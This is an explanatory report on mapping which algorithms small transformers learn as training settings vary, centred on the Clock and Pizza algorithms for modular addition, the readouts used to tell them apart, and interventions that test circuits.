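# Mapping which algorithms neural networks learn as architecture, training settings and data vary

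## What a map of learned algorithms is

An algorithmic phase diagram is a plot of training settings that shows which algorithm a neural network learned at each point. An algorithm here is the step-by-step computation a trained network uses to turn inputs into outputs. To draw the plot, researchers train many networks on the same task, change one or two settings from run to run, and examine each trained network's internals to identify its algorithm. The set of runs is called a sweep, and a line on the plot where the learned algorithm changes is called a boundary.

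Researchers have to look for a neural network's algorithms because nobody writes them. A network is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a measure of error on a set of examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people design this procedure without specifying what the network will learn. Their survey covers mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the computation after training by studying a network's weights and internal signals.

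### The network and its settings

Most of the maps discussed here cover transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A simple example of a task they can learn is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 8 + 6 = 2 when the count restarts after 12. The network receives two numbers and must output their wrapped sum.

The network's first part, the embedding, replaces each input token (a number here, a word or piece of a word in a language model) with a learned vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. An attention head moves information between positions in the input. For every position, it computes a set of weights over the other positions and brings in a weighted mixture of the information they hold. With uniform attention, the weights are all equal, so the head takes a plain average. An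 MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes the result through a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. A final matrix converts the vector into logits, one score for each possible output, and the output with the highest logit is the network's answer.

Because every layer adds to the same running vector, the total after $\ell$ layers is a plain sum:

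$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and the other terms are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in each layer. Because these terms are added together, researchers can split a result into the contributions of individual components and look for a circuit. A circuit is the part of the network (attention heads, neurons and the connections between them) that carries out an algorithm.

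Width is the length of the vectors and depth is the number of layers. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero during training, which penalizes solutions that rely on large weights. The seed is the number that determines a run's random initial weights and data order, so these can differ between two runs whose other settings are identical.

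In-context learning, which comes up repeatedly in this work, is a transformer's ability to pick up a pattern from the input alone, with no change to its weights. Much of it depends on induction heads, attention heads that find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what followed them. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trace the circuit in a two-layer network. The first layer records at each position which token came just before it. The second layer finds positions whose record matches the current token and copies the tokens at those positions.

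Grokking is generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. In the standard demonstration, a transformer trains on a random half of all additions modulo 97. It soon answers that half perfectly but fails on the other half, where its accuracy climbs only much later. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) offers an explanation that it labels as speculation. On this account, the network memorises first because memorising is easy to reach, and its weights grow until weight decay limits them. A general circuit then forms while training accuracy barely changes, and the memorised part fades. The choice of training examples also matters. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) kept the network, the optimiser and the size of the training set unchanged but always put *a* + *b* and *b* +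 *a* in the same half. Over ten seeds, accuracy on the unseen half stayed low.

### Same score, different computation

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two small transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and the other with attention fixed to be uniform. Both reached perfect accuracy. There are only 3,481 possible inputs, and even testing the networks on all of them would give both the same score.

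The two networks' logits still differ. The correct answer's logit varies with the distance between the two inputs in the network with uniform attention, but not in the one with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to two algorithms: the Clock, which adds angles, and the Pizza, which averages two points on a circle.

Accuracy doesn't reveal this difference because it depends only on which logit is largest. In their idealised forms, the Pizza's logits are the Clock's logits multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. That factor is the same for all 59 candidate answers to a given question, so the same answer has the largest logit. To tell the two algorithms apart, a researcher needs a readout, a number computed from the trained network that takes different values under different candidate algorithms. Altering the network can also reveal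 the difference. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings to their six strongest directions, the network with ordinary attention kept 100% accuracy, while the one with uniform attention fell to 91.4%.

### Two kinds of diagram

Researchers use the phrase "phase diagram" for two things. One is a performance diagram, which marks where training succeeds or fails. In the best-known example, from *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Liu, Kitouni and colleagues varied learning rate and weight decay and sorted each run by its accuracy on the training examples and on held-out validation examples.

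| Label | Training accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Validation accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Confusion | No | No | Not applicable |

In Liu and colleagues' small models, grokking lay between comprehension and memorisation, and they took grokking as a sign of badly tuned settings. Tian and colleagues have since applied the four labels to networks learning to compute powers. As they enlarged the range of numbers, and with it the training set, the memorisation region shrank to nothing while a comprehension region appeared and grew. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) contains a similar diagram, in which learning works only in a middle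 region where the signal in the data is strong enough relative to the randomness of the initial weights.

An algorithm diagram shows how a network gets its answers. Zhong and colleagues drew one for one-layer transformers, with width on one axis and attention rate on the other. The attention rate is a setting that runs from 0 (uniform attention) to 1 (ordinary learned attention). Every run they plotted had reached 100% validation accuracy. Liu and colleagues' diagram could distinguish such runs only by how quickly they reached that accuracy, so it would not show the boundary between the Clock and Pizza algorithms.

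This report uses "algorithmic phase" to mean a continuous range of settings in which trained networks use the same algorithm. The term comes from Park, Lubana and colleagues' *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024). Their definition is slightly weaker, as it requires only that a given algorithm explain the network's behaviour. They, and Gibson and colleagues, have mapped four such phases in networks that predict sequences.

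The two kinds of diagram overlap. A network that has only memorised its examples must be computing something different from one that handles new examples, so a boundary between memorisation and comprehension is also a boundary between algorithms. But a boundary between algorithms is not always one between memorisation and comprehension, because "comprehension" covers any algorithm that works. A quick look inside a network does not always show which algorithm it has learned. Liu and colleagues saw a transformer's embeddings form a circle at the moment it generalised, but the Clock and Pizza algorithms both start from a circle.

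### What "phase" means here, and where the analogy is loose

The phase diagram of water has temperature on one axis and pressure on the other, with regions for ice, liquid and vapour. The molecules have the same kind of organisation throughout a region, and it changes at the line between two regions. An algorithm diagram has training settings on its axes, and its regions show which algorithm the network learns. The comparison suggests that a few settings determine the kind of computation and that most small changes to them don't affect it. If the algorithm changed haphazardly from one point to the next, there would be no regions to draw, and studying one network would reveal little about networks trained with similar settings.

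Physicists also classify changes in a system by how its order parameter, a number that summarises the state of the whole system, behaves. The order parameter jumps in a first-order transition, moves continuously away from zero starting at a definite point in a second-order transition, and drifts with no definite starting point in a crossover. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, found all three in a single attention layer learning to copy the preceding token. With softmax attention, the standard kind, the layer switched abruptly from averaging over the whole input to copying once it had about 300 training examples. With linear attention, a simplified kind popular in theoretical work, it went through a second-order transition to averaging and then a crossover towards copying.

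Strictly speaking, no trained network has phase transitions. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) gives the textbook position that they exist only in the limit of an infinitely large system. A finite network can change steeply across a boundary, but the change is still smooth. Zhong and colleagues drew their boundary by fitting a statistical classifier to the runs, and they suspect that some networks near it are hybrids, with some directions of the embedding serving the Clock and others the Pizza. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) uses a much stricter test than most algorithm diagrams do. It treats the size of the training set as the size of the system and applies finite-size scaling, which tests whether measurements at different sizes fall on one common curve after rescaling.

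The map also depends on when training stops. A diagram of water shows its state after everything has settled, but a network may still be changing when training ends. Gibson and colleagues therefore made training time one of their axes, and they found networks that handled new sequences well for a while and later drifted back to relying on the data they had memorised. Chance matters too, because networks with identical settings and different seeds can end up with different algorithms, whereas water at a given temperature and pressure normally settles into the same state. A point on the map is therefore best read as showing which algorithm networks tend to learn under those settings, and a single run is weak evidence of that tendency.

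### Universality and the practical questions

The universality hypothesis is that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. Much interpretability research depends on it, since studying one network for weeks is worthwhile only if the findings apply to others. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that if small networks trained on a single task can learn circuits with nothing in common, a large language model might contain many unrelated circuits for the same task, and finding them all could become a combinatorial problem.

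Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong version, in which their internal representations also converge. They judge the weak version better supported, because similar attention patterns and circuits recur across models, while the evidence for the strong version depends on similarity measures that have proved fragile. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) gathers findings of similar representations across seeds, widths and architectures, while *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) considers the hypothesis unlikely to hold in a strict sense.

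One problem with the hypothesis is that it uses the word "similar" three times without saying how similar. A map makes the word somewhat more precise for the task at hand, because the extent of a region shows how far the settings can move before the algorithm changes. The Clock and the Pizza seemed to be a clear counterexample, since the training data were the same and the networks were nearly the same, but later work disputes whether the two algorithms are really separate.

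A map drawn from small networks may not predict what larger ones do, because the boundaries between algorithms move with size. Zhong and colleagues found that wider networks needed a higher attention rate before the Clock algorithm took over, and Park and colleagues found that model size changed the amount of data diversity (the number of distinct data sources in training) at which one algorithm replaced another. They warn that results from one configuration may be a poor guide to another. If the boundaries move in a regular way, the map could still be extrapolated to larger networks.

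The other question is whether developers can choose training settings that lead to a more inspectable network, meaning one in which a person or tool can find, describe and test the circuit behind a behaviour with reasonable effort. Settings give some control over performance. Liu and colleagues eliminated grokking with strong dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and the network then generalised in under 1,000 steps. This does not establish that settings can steer a network towards one working algorithm rather than another. Such steering is worth doing only if the chosen algorithm is easier to inspect and the network loses little accuracy by using it.

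## Choosing a task and writing down the candidate algorithms

To sort trained networks by algorithm, researchers first need a list of candidate algorithms. A good task has several exact solutions, each simple enough to write as a formula. The formulas must predict different traces in a trained network, such as different logits, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell the algorithms apart. Training must also take little compute, since a map requires hundreds of runs.

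Modular addition does well on all of these criteria. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to add modulo 59 in 11 to 12 minutes on one graphics processor, so 500 runs would take about 100 hours. The task is also small enough to check a formula against every logit for every input, about 205,000 numbers. Park and colleagues' sequence-prediction task, built from Markov chains, offers a similar choice of solutions, but modular addition has simpler formulas.

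### The Clock: adding angles

The Clock starts by placing each number on a circle. With $p$ numbers in total, the number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and the whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. When $k = 1$, the numbers run round the circle in order, and a larger $k$ puts them in a different order. The embedding of $a$ is the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$.

The next step adds the two angles, using the school identities:

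$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

Finally, the network scores each candidate answer $c$ by how closely its angle matches the summed angle:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}(c) = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

On a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, each hour is 30°. For 8 + 6, the angles are 240° and 180°. They add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. Candidate 2 scores cos 0° = 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, directly opposite, scores −1. The correct answer also scores 1 for every other pair of inputs.

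*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* first described this algorithm, in one-layer transformers that add modulo 113. The last step is easy for a network because it is a weighted sum with fixed weights. The middle step is harder because it multiplies a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$.

Attention can supply that multiplication, because a head's attention weights and the information they multiply can both depend on the input. Suppose a head gives weight $A$ to the first number and $1 - A$ to the second, and that it moves the values $v_a$ and $v_b$. If $A = \tfrac12 + \gamma(\cos wa - \cos wb)$ for some constant $\gamma$, the output is

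$$A v_a + (1-A) v_b = \tfrac12 (v_a + v_b) + \gamma(\cos wa - \cos wb)(v_a - v_b)$$

If the values are $\sin wa$ and $\sin wb$, multiplying out the last term gives $-\gamma \sin(w(a+b))$, the sine the Clock uses, plus terms that depend on only one input, which later layers must remove. In the network that *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* analyzes, the attention weights of all four heads fit this form (with matching sine terms) almost perfectly. Two of the heads did the multiplication, and the other two mainly made the embeddings larger.

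When attention is uniform, $A$ is always one half. The product disappears and only the average is left.

### The Pizza: averaging two points

The Pizza works from that average. The midpoint of the two embeddings is

$$\tfrac12(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint's direction depends on half the sum of the two angles, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the inputs are. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. On the 12-hour clock, 1 + 1 and 7 + 7 both make 2, and their midpoints lie at 30° and 210°, on opposite sides of the centre. The region closest to each line is a pair of opposite slices, which gives the algorithm its name.

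To get from the line to the answer, the network has to double the angle. Doubling 30° gives 60°, and doubling 210° gives 420°, which is 60° again. No multiplication of inputs is needed for this, because of a convenient approximation:

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

The two sides never differ by more than about 0.17. An MLP layer with ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero, can compute absolute values exactly, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Zhong and colleagues give a worked version. For a midpoint $(x, y)$, the network computes

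$$C = |x| - |y| \approx \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b))$$

$$S = \frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt2} \approx \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\sin(w(a+b))$$

It then scores each candidate as the Clock does, by comparing the direction of $(C, S)$ with the candidate's own angle:

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}(c) = \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

For 8 + 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43). It lies at 210°, and its distance from the centre is cos 30° = 0.87. The two formulas give $C$ = 0.32 and $S$ = 0.61, a direction of about 63°. The hour 2 is at exactly 60°, so 63° is much closer to it than to any other hour.

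The extra factor in front lets us tell the two algorithms apart. The table applies the idealised formulas to four ways to get 2.

| Sum | Hours apart | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 | Pizza's lead over 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| 9 + 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Pizza fails completely when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. The pairs (1, 7), (2, 8) and (3, 9) have the sums 8, 10 and 12, but their midpoints are all at the centre, so later layers cannot distinguish them. With 59 numbers, no two points are exactly opposite, but the factor still falls below 0.03 for the pairs that come closest, and a small error elsewhere in the network can then change the answer.

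A network could double the angle with a different circuit and still have this weakness. Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of $\cos wa$, $\sin wa$, $\cos wb$ and $\sin wb$ contains the factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$ if it uses the same weights for $a$ and $b$. They therefore identify the Pizza by this factor rather than by a particular circuit.

### Why networks use several circles

Trained networks rely on more than one circle, so Zhong and colleagues studied each circle separately using a procedure they call circle isolation. They found the principal components of the embeddings, the directions along which the embeddings vary most, and kept only two at a time, which left a single circle.

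The network with uniform attention got 32.8% of sums right using only its strongest circle. Its accuracy dropped to zero at certain distances between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts, while the accuracy of the network with ordinary attention did not depend on the distance. The Pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variance in the uniform-attention network's logits for each of three isolated circles, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

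Keeping three circles instead of one gives the 91.4% accuracy reported earlier for the six strongest directions. More circles help because each frequency puts different pairs opposite each other and the network adds the circles' logits, so one circle can compensate on pairs that another handles poorly. For example, among 59 numbers, two that are 29 apart are almost opposite when $k = 1$ but neighbours when $k = 2$, because 2 × 29 = 58 is one step short of a full turn.

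The Clock also benefits from several circles, but for a different reason. On a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* gives an example with 113 numbers. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the scores from the two circles rules it out. An answer that is off by 16 scores above 0.96 on both circles, so a third circle, at frequency 52, is needed to lower its score.

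The number of circles needed grows slowly with the modulus. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove a bound for logits of the Clock's form with randomly chosen frequencies. Their formula gives five circles for a modulus of 59 and nine for a modulus of 5,900, if the correct answer should lead every other by at least a tenth of the maximum score with 90% probability. In the networks they trained, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

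Zhong and colleagues found a more specific repair as well. The three main circles in their uniform-attention network each had a partner at twice the frequency, which they call an accompanying pizza. Doubling the frequency brings opposite points together. On the 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 both move to 60°, so their midpoint is no longer at the centre. Reversing its direction gives 240°, which is the position of 8, the correct answer. In general, the partner circle adds

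$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

to the logits, which supports the correct answer most strongly when the inputs are opposite. The partners mattered little by the end of training, since removing them lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. In a run that Zhong and colleagues examined after 600 passes through the data, removing a similar circle cost more, taking accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. They conjecture that the partners form early to cover the main circles' weakness and that weight decay later makes them less important.

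### How the MLP doubles the angle

The derivation above shows that a ReLU layer can double an angle, but a trained layer has hundreds of neurons and need not use the same method. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling mainly by running the network on all inputs. Yip and colleagues studied one-layer transformers with uniform attention and 512 MLP neurons to find out how the neurons produce it.

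Most neurons in their main network respond to a single frequency and write to the logits at that same frequency. Each also has a phase, $\varphi$, which shifts the wave it responds to. The phase of its output wave is almost exactly $2\varphi$, and the phases are spread roughly evenly round the circle. Leaving out the distance factor, a neuron's contribution to the logit for $c$ is therefore its activation, $\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(w(a+b)/2 + \varphi)]$, times $\cos(wc + 2\varphi)$. Adding up many such neurons approximates an integral over all phases:

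$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc + 2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The right-hand side is the score required for the Pizza algorithm. In this account, the MLP performs numerical integration, estimating the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron.

Yip and colleagues found that the approximation is good, with a relative error of 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also used the explanation to prove upper limits on the error using only the weights, without running the network on every input. Those limits were much looser, at 48% to 70%. A limit below 100% means the explanation captures something real about the layer, but the gap between the proven limits and the measured error shows that it is incomplete. They say they cannot yet account efficiently for how errors in neighbouring rectangles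 cancel.

In 100 of 151 networks trained with different seeds, every neuron read and wrote the same main frequency. Within those 100, the integration error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubled phases in a simpler network with no attention, trained to add modulo 23. When they replaced ReLU after training, accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with the identity function. ReLU is half its input plus half the absolute value of that input. When the phases are evenly spread, the input terms cancel across neurons, so the output depends on the absolute-value terms, as in the Pizza algorithm.

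They also show that using every frequency does not fully remove the Pizza's weakness. In an idealised network that squares instead of applying ReLU, the logits for $a + b$ have false peaks at $2a$ and $2b$, half as high as the true one. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the highest logit would be at 11, with smaller peaks at 6 and 16.

Yip and colleagues found that a network can use the Pizza algorithm and still have logits that look like the Clock's, which complicates the use of logits as a trace. The full logits of their Pizza network fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with $R^2$ values (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 and 0.86. This happened because each neuron also had a weaker second wave, usually at twice the main frequency. The second wave adds a term of the same form as the accompanying pizzas, which strengthens the correct answer for nearly opposite inputs and so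 hides the dependence on distance. When they kept only the contribution from the absolute-value part of ReLU, the Pizza formula fitted better, at 0.99 against 0.85. The second wave probably also explains why the Pizza formula did so well after circle isolation, which removes the doubled frequencies.

### Solutions missing from the list

Many networks that solve the task fit neither formula. Zhong and colleagues found some embeddings that lay along a line and others that traced looping curves in three dimensions. To filter these out, they defined circularity, a score that measures how closely each of the first four principal components follows a wave of a single frequency. They counted a network as circular if it scored at least 99.5%.

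Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers passed the test, and the shares for two, three and four layers were 10%, 12% and 6%. The test is strict and could reject some networks that do use circles, because principal components can mix two circles of equal strength. Even so, the Clock and the Pizza were candidates for only a minority of the runs, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms in the other runs for later work. Their best-known map omits those runs, and a version that includes them is noisier.

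An incomplete list does more damage when a network using an unlisted algorithm is mistaken for one using a listed algorithm than when runs are left out, because that gap is easy to report. Such a mistake can happen when a network receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. *On the geometry and topology of representations* reports that the first layer then keeps the two positions separate, so the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Describing the torus takes four dimensions, while the Pizza's midpoints need only two. No one had listed the torus, although the paper treats it as a variant of a single algorithm that all these networks share.

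*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) contains a construction that helps to explain why such a network resembles a Clock. Each neuron applies ReLU to $\cos(wa + \varphi_1) + \cos(wb + \varphi_2)$, with two independent random phases, and writes to the logits with phase $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2$. The paper proves that the answer is correct with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. In a single neuron, the Pizza's factor becomes

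$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b) + \varphi_1 - \varphi_2}{2}\right|$$

so each neuron is weak on different pairs. Averaged over many neurons, the factor is the same for every pair, about 0.64. The logits then have the Clock's form even though no step multiplies one input by the other.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* reports that trained networks of this kind look like Clocks on the two readouts that Zhong and colleagues used to draw their map. A researcher with only two names to choose from would label them "Clock" and might conclude that they had learned to multiply.

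Something similar happened with a related task, combining permutations (reorderings of a list). According to McCracken and colleagues, one team extended the Clock's idea into a general algorithm and reported finding it in networks trained on both modular addition and permutations. Another team later examined permutation networks trained under identical conditions and rejected that account. They found circuits based on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that divide up a group of permutations.

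Researchers can avoid some of these mistakes by leaving a network unlabelled when no formula on the list fits its logits well. This would not prevent them from mislabelling the torus networks, whose logits closely resemble the Clock's. To tell the two apart, researchers have to check whether the first layer has already multiplied the inputs or still holds them separately.

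## Sorting trained networks and drawing the boundary

After listing the candidate algorithms, a researcher has to decide which one each trained network uses, applying the same method across hundreds of networks. The researcher can compare a network's outputs with each candidate's formula, compute a readout from its internals, or change one part of the network and check whether the outputs change as a candidate predicts. Such interventions can give the strongest evidence but take the most work, so researchers usually label every network from outputs or readouts and intervene on only a few.

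### Comparing outputs with the formulas

For addition modulo 59, fitting a formula to every logit takes moments. The method suits any task whose candidates predict exact outputs. Gibson and colleagues used it on networks that predict the next symbol in a sequence from a Markov chain, where each symbol depends only on the one before it. A network could memorise the training chains or estimate statistics from the context, and in either case it could use the frequencies of single symbols or of neighbouring pairs. That makes four candidates. They scored each network's predictions $\pi_\theta$ against each candidate's predictions $\hat\pi$:

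$$D(\hat\pi, \pi_\theta) = \tfrac12 \left\langle \mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \right\rangle_{\text{training chains}} + \tfrac12 \left\langle \mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \right\rangle_{\text{new chains}}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ more. The angle brackets denote averages over many sequences. The new chains matter because, on a long sequence from a training chain, a network that recalls the chain and one that estimates it from the context make almost the same predictions.

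Comparing outputs can't distinguish two candidates that predict similar outputs. With many training chains, some of Gibson and colleagues' networks produced outputs close to those of both single-symbol candidates, because both give every symbol a nearly equal chance. A good fit therefore narrows the list of candidates, but it doesn't show how the network computes its answer.

### Readouts for the Clock and the Pizza

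Zhong and colleagues needed a method that could label runs automatically, and they defined two readouts for the purpose. Gradient symmetricity measures whether the network treats its two inputs alike. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding is the list of rates at which the logit changes as each number in the embedding changes. For a set $S$ of triples (two inputs $a$ and $b$ and a candidate answer $c$), the readout is

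$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(a,b,c) \in S} \mathrm{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a}, \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right), \qquad \mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u||v|}$$

where $Q_{abc}$ is the logit for $c$. The similarity is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

The Pizza depends on the embeddings only through their sum, so its two gradients are identical and it scores 1. For an ideal Clock with one circle, the gradients are at the angles $w(c-b)$ and $w(c-a)$, so their similarity is $\cos(w(a-b))$, which averages to zero over all pairs of inputs.

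Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies for reasons other than the distance between the inputs. If $L_{i,j}$ is the logit of the correct answer to $i + j$, then

$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{d} \mathrm{std}\left(L_{i,i+d} \mid i\right)}{\mathrm{std}\left(L_{i,j} \mid i,j\right)}$$

The numerator of $q$ is the standard deviation of the correct logits among pairs that are $d$ apart, averaged over $d$. The denominator is the standard deviation of the correct logits over all pairs. In an ideal Pizza, pairs at the same distance have the same correct logit, so $q = 0$.

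For an ideal Clock, $q$ is undefined (0/0), because the correct logit is the same for every pair and both standard deviations are zero. The score of a real Clock network therefore depends on the pattern of its departures from the ideal, regardless of their size. If the departures depend only on the sum $a + b$, then $q$ is exactly 1 for an odd modulus, because the pairs at each distance cover every sum once. If they depend only on the distance, even a nearly perfect Clock scores 0, like a Pizza. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in their Clock network, its correct logits varied with the sum. They suspect that the last step, which scores the candidate answers, is imperfect.

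The third measure, circularity, decides which networks the other two apply to. If $v_{l,j}$ is the value of the $l$-th principal component of the embeddings for the number $j$, then

$$c = \frac14 \sum_{l=1}^{4} \max_k \left( \frac{2}{p \sum_j v_{l,j}^2} \left| \sum_j v_{l,j}\, e^{2\pi i jk/p} \right|^2 \right)$$

The expression in brackets is the share of a component's variation that a wave of frequency $k$ accounts for. It equals 1 for a pure wave.

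Zhong and colleagues call their network with uniform attention Model A and their network with ordinary attention Model B. The table lists both networks' scores alongside those of the idealised formulas.

| Readout | Ideal Pizza | Model A | Ideal Clock | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 100% | 99.37% | 0% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 | 0.17 | Undefined | 0.85 |
| Circularity | 100% | About 99.8% | 100% | About 99.8% |

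Model A is thus the Pizza and Model B is the Clock. One sentence in Zhong and colleagues' paper, at the start of the section on the algorithmic phase space, reverses these labels by mistake; the rest of the paper and all the measurements agree with the table.

Distance irrelevance is easier to interpret as a share of variance. If the logits spread by about the same amount at every distance, distance explains a share $1 - q^2$ of their variance, which is 97% for Model A and 28% for Model B.

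When the two readouts conflict, Zhong and colleagues use distance irrelevance to decide whether a network is a Pizza, and gradient symmetricity to rule out the Clock. High symmetricity alone is weak evidence for the Pizza, since any algorithm that starts by adding the embeddings would have it. Uniform attention nearly guarantees a high score because every head gives the two inputs equal weight, and only a direct path that carries the second number past the attention layer treats them differently. In networks with uniform attention, gradient symmetricity therefore partly measures the attention setting that the researcher chose.

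Both readouts take little compute. Zhong and colleagues computed gradient symmetricity on 100 random triples, which for an ideal one-circle Clock leaves a sampling error of about 0.07. *On the geometry and topology of representations* removes this error by using all of the roughly 205,000 triples, which a graphics processor can handle in one batch. Even so, the scores of networks with uniform and ordinary attention overlapped substantially, and neither readout completely separated the two types. Gradient symmetricity separated them better than distance irrelevance did, by 0.78 against 0.21 on a measure that is zero when the two groups' scores have the same distribution. Whether the overlap means that both types run the same algorithm is disputed.

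Other tasks need other readouts. Gibson and colleagues used attention patterns to measure how strongly the first layer attends to the preceding symbol, how strongly the second layer behaves like an induction head, and how many positions each layer spreads its attention over. These measurements identify both kinds of network that use pairs of symbols. They can't separate memorising from generalising in networks that use single symbols, because the first layer spreads its attention widely in both cases, so output comparison is needed to tell those two apart.

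Theory can sometimes supply the readouts. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) study attention-only transformers on tasks that require looking up and copying earlier tokens. They prove that a network that starts on a low-dimensional surface in weight space stays on it throughout training. Each coordinate of the surface stands for one elementary action in one component, such as matching identical tokens, so the coordinates show which circuits the network has learned. They haven't proved that training moves other networks onto the surface, although it did in their experiments.

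A readout designed to distinguish two candidate algorithms can't reveal a third. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes a way to sort networks without listing the candidates in advance. The experiment used 1,000 networks with two hidden neurons, trained on XOR (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1). The analysis removed differences in the weights that don't affect the function, such as the order of the neurons. Clustering the weights then gave six types of solution, each with 25 to 88 networks. But comparing weights directly becomes much harder as networks grow.

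### Intervening on parts of the network

An intervention tests whether a component has the role it would have under a candidate algorithm. Gibson and colleagues traced circuits by taking each connection between components in turn, replacing its signal with that signal's average over many inputs, and measuring how much the predictions changed. They also used patching, which copies an internal signal from one run into another. In the networks that memorise pairs, the second attention layer produces a vector that identifies the current chain. When they moved this vector from a sequence of chain B into a sequence of chain A, the network predicted as if it were reading chain B. Comparing outputs could not have shown where the network stores this information.

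The test is most useful when each candidate algorithm predicts a different result. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) gives such predictions for models that track a changing state. One candidate computes the state's parity (whether it is even or odd) in a fixed number of layers and works out the rest separately. If a model uses this algorithm, the effect of patching should depend on whether the two runs have the same parity. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal signals should also recover the parity perfectly from a fixed depth onwards, while its accuracy on the full state keeps improving in later layers.

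Interventions need a control, because damage to any part of a network can change its outputs. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) switches off the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer for comparison. In one language model with about a billion weights, the first random choice gave 36%, but eight further choices averaged 8%. The paper recommends using at least five random choices when the control shows a large or surprising effect.

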